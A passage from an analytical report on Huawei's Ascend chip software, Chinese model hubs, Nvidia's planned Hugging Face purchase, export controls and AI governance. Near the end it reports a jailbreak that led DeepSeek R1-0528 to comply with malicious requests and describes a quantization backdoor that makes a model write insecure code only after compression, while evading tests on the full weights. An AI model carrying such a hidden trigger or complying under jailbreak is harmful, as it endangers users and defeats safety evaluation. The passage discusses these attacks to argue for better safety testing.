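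The growth is more informative. In July the community had more than 3,500 monthly active developers and 67 projects, according to 钛媒体's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026). The number of developers would then have grown by almost half in two months, unless Huawei counted "developers" in July and "users" in September differently. Zhu also said that outside developers now outnumbered Huawei's own and that the community was adding more than 30,000 lines of code a day. In 2024 users were complaining that they had to wait for Huawei to optimize every model, so this is real progress. But some of the outsiders may work for Huawei's business partners, and lines of code are a poor measure of quality, especially now that AI can write so many.

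None of these numbers shows that Ascend has passed a turning point. That would require developers to choose Ascend even when they could easily get Nvidia chips, and few in China have had that choice.

### Is Huawei's software mature?

Outside observers disagree about this, partly because they judged different versions of CANN. McMahon was pessimistic in May 2025. The latest posts on Huawei's CANN forums were then several months old, and one Zhihu commenter guessed that CANN would not be stable and easy to use until 2027. In *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, the research firm Forrester was impressed by the hardware of CloudMatrix, Huawei's 2025 system of 384 Ascend chips. But it thought that CANN "still feels early", that its community was small, and that moving code from CUDA took too much work. Forrester was describing CANN 7.0, though Huawei had released version 8.0 in September 2024.

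The Brussels think tank Bruegel was more hopeful in June 2026. Its *Stack battles* (2026) describes CANN as "still maturing" and the outcome of its contest with CUDA as uncertain, but credits torch_npu with lowering the biggest barrier to leaving Nvidia. It also says that Chinese developers continue to report serious problems, but it cites a Financial Times article from September 2024, which is weak evidence about CANN in 2026.

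By October 2026 Shan and Patel considered Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed", and they expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. Their verdict deserves the most weight because it is the most recent of these and the only one that draws on DeepSeek's September tools. But it applies more to DeepSeek, which has exceptionally good kernel programmers, than to a university group that needs to get an unusual model working within days. In December an analyst quoted in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) still described years of "high barriers and slow returns" in adapting software to Ascend, and hoped that DeepSeek's code would spare others the same work. Chu writes for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper that has little reason to exaggerate Huawei's difficulties.

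### Chip supply is now the tighter limit

For companies with good engineers, getting enough chips now looks harder than programming them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China trailed the United States in AI by 6 to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, according to Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026). *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (TechNews 科技新報, 2026) reports that he was optimistic about Chinese chips and saw a historic opportunity to replace Nvidia's. But in November he put Huawei's technology about two years behind, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

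Huawei planned to make 750,000 950PR chips in 2026, and Zuhair names chip volume as one of the main limits on Huawei's progress. Part of the difficulty, according to Shan and Patel, is that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks manufactured meet the intended specification. Huawei pairs weaker processors with weaker memory and sells them as lesser versions.

Weaker chips make the shortage worse, because customers need more of them. If the 950PR performed as well against the rival as the 950DT does in DeepSeek's service, 750,000 of them would replace only about 280,000 of the rival's cards. The number is probably lower, since the 950PR has slower memory. Better software can get more work out of the available chips where kernels are still inefficient, but DeepSeek's most important kernels have little room left to improve.

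### What model hubs add

Most of the reasons for China's progress have little to do with hubs. The torch_npu adapter lets developers keep their PyTorch code, and DeepSeek's tools help them make it fast. Demand for Huawei's chips comes largely from American and Chinese government policy. American export controls limit the alternatives, while Beijing supports domestic chips with subsidies, cheap energy and preferences in public purchasing. Together, these policies give Huawei what Bruegel calls a "captive market". A company under that pressure will find a way to run its models on Ascend even if no hub offers a converted copy.

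AI may soon do more of the conversion itself. In 2025 McMahon suggested that Huawei could adopt the approach of the Japanese company Sakana AI, which had built a system that turns PyTorch code into CUDA kernels, and use it for CANN. AI has become much better at programming since then. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in 2026 that fast-moving AI technology might weaken CUDA's hold, according to *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026). AI might weaken hubs too, because fewer people will need a copy of a model that someone else has adapted to Ascend if an AI agent can do the work in an afternoon.

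A hub can be a good place to distribute a model's weights together with the code to run them. According to Hugging Face, when DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in 2025, developers could get working code for Ascend on the same day as the weights and test the model on their own chips. But developers can also publish such code elsewhere. DeepSeek put DeepInfer and its Ascend tools on GitHub, an American site. SGLang publishes its own tested settings for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 8 or 16 Ascend cards. Even China Telecom, whose cloud business helped found Modelers, released TeleChat3 on GitHub and ModelScope, according to RCR Wireless.

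McMahon, Bruegel and Forrester do not mention Modelers, and nobody seems to have published an assessment of its effect. Neither their complaints about CANN nor Shan and Patel's praise for Huawei's ecosystem shows how well Modelers works. Judging its contribution would require knowing how many people with Ascend chips use its models and software images, and how many of them would otherwise have given up or stayed with Nvidia. Students and small companies are the most likely to benefit. Whether they use Ascend at all could depend on having a working image, but they probably account for only a small share of China's AI computing.

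## What does a separate Chinese AI stack mean for competition and governance?

China's own AI chips, software and model hubs reduce US leverage over Chinese AI companies, though they are still unproven abroad. They also make AI harder to govern, because rules tied to Nvidia's chips do not cover Huawei's, and a model that passes a safety test on one system may behave differently on another.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

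Hugging Face, the model hub whose commands openMind copies, may soon belong to Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on September 3 that the company had agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). *英伟达抛千亿收购，中国会出手吗？* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site Guancha, puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia is mainly paying for a site where more than 18 million people already look for models.

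Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, keep supporting other companies' chips, and never require developers to use Nvidia's. Nvidia could keep this promise and still favor its own chips. Another Guancha article, *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (2026), points to small decisions that add up, such as which model is easiest to deploy, which serving program gets optimized first, and which chips are first to get support for a new number format. Nvidia would also know before its competitors which models are gaining users.

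Chen Jia, an independent researcher quoted in *英伟达豪掷140亿美元收购Hugging Face？* (杨, 2026), called Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face a systemic risk for Chinese developers who rely on open models and data. Guancha says that Chinese labs made about 41 percent of the models on Hugging Face, but that figure is probably their share of downloads. Either way, Chinese labs reach much of their foreign audience through a site that an American chip maker is about to own.

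Nvidia expects to close its $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal in the first half of 2027, but the US Justice Department is looking into whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). American and European reviews will probably focus on whether Hugging Face stays neutral between chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*.

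China's market regulator has not announced a review, and the deal is probably below the size that requires a filing. Companies must file only if at least two of those involved each have yearly sales in China of more than 800 million yuan. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about 1.05 billion yuan, so about three-quarters of it would have to come from China to meet that threshold. But Guancha notes that the regulator can demand a filing for a smaller deal if it has evidence of harm to competition.

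The regulator has used such powers against Nvidia before. It approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on conditions meant to protect competition, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken them, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025). China could ask for similar conditions on this deal, such as equal treatment for Ascend. It could also use a review as leverage in trade talks, regardless of how the deal would affect developers.

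### What a Chinese hub can protect against

Developers in China risk losing access to American platforms such as Hugging Face, but so far the restrictions have come from the Chinese side. Semafor reported in October 2023 that people in China could no longer reach Hugging Face without a workaround. An American cutoff is also possible. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Nvidia has warned that government restrictions on Chinese models could hurt its business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Whichever side blocked access, developers in China could still download whatever Modelers or ModelScope had already copied.

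A Chinese hub can also make up for poorer support for Chinese chips, since Modelers supplies software images and settings for Ascend that Nvidia has no reason to produce. This protection is incomplete because Modelers' instructions for Qwen3.5 require a specific version of Transformers, which Hugging Face maintains. Transformers is open source, so Nvidia cannot take back the versions already published. But if Nvidia's staff were slow to accept changes that Ascend needs, Huawei would have to maintain its own copy and update it for each new model.

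No Chinese hub can easily give labs the foreign users they reach on Hugging Face. ModelScope claims more users than Hugging Face does, yet Guancha argues that China still lacks a site that developers around the world treat as the default. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on both ModelScope and Hugging Face. By August 2026, developers in China and abroad had made 151,448 models from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, 4.7 times the number made from Meta's Llama. A Chinese lab that left Hugging Face for Modelers would lose most of that audience.

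### Did export controls help Huawei?

Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, called them a failure in Taipei in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, while Chinese companies had gained the motivation and government support to develop faster. Events since then give his argument some support. DeepSeek, which cannot buy all the chips it needs, wrote fast kernels for Ascend and gave them away. It would have had much less reason to do so if it had unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

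American export controls supplied many of the customers willing to put up with Huawei's unfinished software, though China wanted its own chips anyway. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put it on the Entity List. Beijing has since held back Nvidia's H200 even though Washington allows its sale, so ending the American controls would not by itself end Huawei's protection from Nvidia.

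Huang has a financial interest in selling to China, though Nvidia has done well without those sales. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for its second quarter of fiscal 2027, up 106 percent from a year earlier. It assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China when it forecast the next quarter. The controls do not appear to have left Nvidia short of money for research.

Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues the opposite in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He estimated that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and about 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster and its suppliers could make far more of them. Even Huawei's earlier output depended partly on a breach of the rules. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported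 in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies, the main pieces of silicon in Huawei's AI chips, for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. DeepSeek's founder also blames China's lag mainly on a lack of computing power.

One objection to McGuire is that the chip shortage may be temporary. In June 2025 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's plan for 2026 was 750,000 of the 950PR alone. Once Chinese factories can make enough chips, the kernels and adapters that companies wrote during the shortage will still be there to make those chips more useful. The delay caused by the controls therefore helps the United States most if it uses that time.

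The two sides are partly talking about different rules. Limits on selling finished chips increase demand for Ascend, while limits on selling chipmaking equipment and advanced memory reduce how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. A government could relax the limits on finished chips and keep those on equipment and memory. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended something like this in July 2025, when he said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. That approach can work only if Beijing allows the chips to be imported.

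The export controls have probably sped up the development of Huawei's software and slowed Chinese AI as a whole. Neither effect can be measured well, because we can't observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted. The evidence for the slowdown is stronger, since Chinese labs complain about it and are well placed to know.

### Ascend outside China

Huawei Cloud's new overseas rental of the Ascend 950 is a fairer test of the software than the Chinese market. Many of these customers can also rent Nvidia chips, so they will choose Ascend only if it is cheap enough or works well enough. Renting makes Ascend easier to try, because customers do not need to buy servers or find the right version of CANN. However, the chips are in short supply, so each one Huawei rents overseas is unavailable to a customer waiting in China.

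Foreign customers also face a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS published guidance on General Prohibition 10, which bars people from dealing in goods they know were made or transferred in violation of US export controls. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed their advanced chips with American software or made them with American equipment, without the required licenses. Anyone who buys or uses such a chip could therefore break US law, even outside the United States. The guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

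BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated the rules, then changed the wording to a warning about risk. The guidance does not name the 950, which came later, but the same reasoning would apply if Huawei made it with American equipment. It is less clear whether renting time on a chip in Huawei's data center counts as using it, and a company with American customers or suppliers may avoid renting for that reason. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped enforce the American measures could be breaking Chinese law, so companies that do business in both countries have no entirely safe choice.

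A Malaysian deputy minister announced on May 19, 2025 that the country would put 3,000 Ascend chips into service by the end of 2026, but withdrew the remarks a day later, which shows how sensitive the issue is.

Chinese models can spread abroad without these problems because they also run on Nvidia chips, so Qwen's popularity on Hugging Face doesn't show that Ascend is spreading. Lee's *China gains ground in open AI race* describes Chinese models reaching more foreign users while Nvidia gets closer to companies' decisions about where to run them.

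Huawei's own models are harder to use in Europe. Version 1.0 of the openPangu license, which covers openPangu 718B, requires users to promise not to download, run or deploy the model in the European Union, directly or indirectly. A European company could technically get the files from GitCode, but would have no right to use them in the EU. Because of this restriction, openPangu is open-weight but not open source in the usual sense.

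The likely reason for the restriction is the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Other companies have responded similarly. Tencent (2025) excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its license for HunyuanImage 3.0, and Meta withheld the rights to its multimodal Llama 4 models from companies based in the EU. The restriction has an extra drawback for Huawei because openPangu is its main way of showing what Ascend can do.

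### Why rules tied to Nvidia chips lose force

The United States can attach conditions to an Nvidia chip because Nvidia needs a license to export it. BIS has used this power to require screening by Chinese buyers and to restrict renting chips abroad. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would also require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips.

None of this works on a chip that Huawei makes and sells in China, because Huawei doesn't need an American license to deliver it and has no reason to add an American tracking system. BIS can still threaten foreign users under General Prohibition 10, but it has little power over a Chinese company that has already lost access to American suppliers. Each time a developer moves a model to Ascend, the United States therefore loses some influence over that developer.

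These rules still have some effect while Ascend chips are scarce. A lab that serves its models on Ascend but trains them on Nvidia chips still has something to lose. If DeepSeek trains its next major model on Ascend, as sources have told 赵 it will, that will be a bigger change than serving its models there.

Rules based on the amount of computing used in training do not depend on the brand of chip. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. TeleChat3's 105-billion-parameter model took about one twenty-fifth of that, calculated from the model size and amount of training text that China Telecom disclosed. When a lab discloses neither, outsiders have to estimate the computing used from the lab's chips, and it is harder to find out how many Ascend chips a Chinese lab has than how many chips Nvidia sold.

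Beijing would find this much easier because Huawei is the main supplier and is subject to Chinese law. China's government could require Huawei to report large customers or refuse service to a risky project. As Ascend spreads, control over computing power therefore mostly shifts from Washington to Beijing rather than disappearing. Any agreement between the two countries to limit the training of dangerous models would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and the United States could not use export licenses to verify China's compliance.

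### Can a safety test on Nvidia chips be trusted on Ascend?

A safety test measures a model together with the software and chips that run it. Running the same model on different software or chips usually changes the results only slightly, but measured cases show that the difference can matter and that the chip is often not the cause.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from Zhipu, scored differently depending on which company hosted it (*Why benchmarking is hard*, 2025). This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the chip, because hosts also differ in how they compress the weights, how long an answer they allow, and how they handle errors.

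A similar test by the company Artificial Analysis in August 2025 produced results with a clearer explanation. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3 percent on a math competition at several hosts but only 80 percent on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer said Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, which ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. Updating the software fixed the problem without a change of chip.

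Results can vary even on one kind of chip. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. The number of requests the server processed together varied, which changed the order in which its kernels added numbers. When they used kernels that always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

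Hardware does have some effect on a model's answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model in a 16-bit format and found that its accuracy varied by up to 9 percent depending on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together. All the GPUs were Nvidia chips, which share the same basic software. Moving to Ascend replaces that software too, so answers can diverge in more ways.

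Software written for one kind of chip can also have faults that never appear on another. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, reported in September 2025 that it had set up its Google chips incorrectly, which made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A safety test on Nvidia chips would have missed both that mistake and a separate bug in the compiler for the Google chips, which sometimes dropped the most likely next word.

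Rounding differences on Ascend matter most when a model's safety test result is close to the pass mark. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the center used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Rounding differences would not make that model safe. But they could matter under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, which tells companies to test a model on at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and to require a refusal rate of at least 95 percent. On a 300-question test, a model must refuse 285 to pass, so a single changed answer could change the result.

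Nobody seems to have published a careful comparison of the same safety test on Nvidia and Ascend. It would not be difficult to do:

1. Run the same weights in the same number format on both chips, with the same version of vLLM and the same settings.
2. Repeat the test several times on each chip, to learn how much the results vary by chance.
3. Switch to the 8-bit weights that most Ascend users would download, and test again.

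The first two steps would show the effect of the chip and its kernels, and the third would show the effect of compression. Until someone does this, a company that deploys a model on Ascend should repeat its safety tests there, just as it has to repeat its accuracy tests.

### What hubs can do about risky models

A hub controls who can publish, which files it hosts and who can download them. It can scan files for malicious code, ask users to identify themselves before they download a sensitive model, and delete a model. But it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on an offensive message board, after researchers objected, but copies stayed available elsewhere. More hubs in more countries make it harder to withdraw a model, especially when tools such as openMind can download from several of them.

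If Modelers finds prohibited material posted by a user, China's Cybersecurity Law requires it to stop the material from spreading, keep a record and report it to the authorities. The law suits text and images better than model weights, because nobody can tell from a model's files what it will produce.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop a model without offering such a service. Someone who only uploads weights to Modelers may have few duties under these rules, while a public demo of the model in one of the site's online spaces could count as a service. A company that later builds a public chatbot with the weights must meet all the requirements. Most of the checking therefore happens where the public uses a model, and the rules do little about someone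 who downloads one for private use.

Converted models need their own security tests. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can publish a model that behaves normally at full precision but writes insecure code once a user compresses it, so testing only the original weights would miss the attack. The paper tested compression formats common on Nvidia chips, but a hub that distributes 8-bit models for Ascend should take the risk seriously.

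Modelers is well placed to test models for safety, because it already publishes the weights, software image and startup settings together. It could run a standard set of safety tests on each combination and post the results beside the download, with the exact versions of CANN and vLLM, so that developers with the same chips could repeat them. This would help the students and small companies that are least able to test a model themselves, though a determined attacker could still use another hub.
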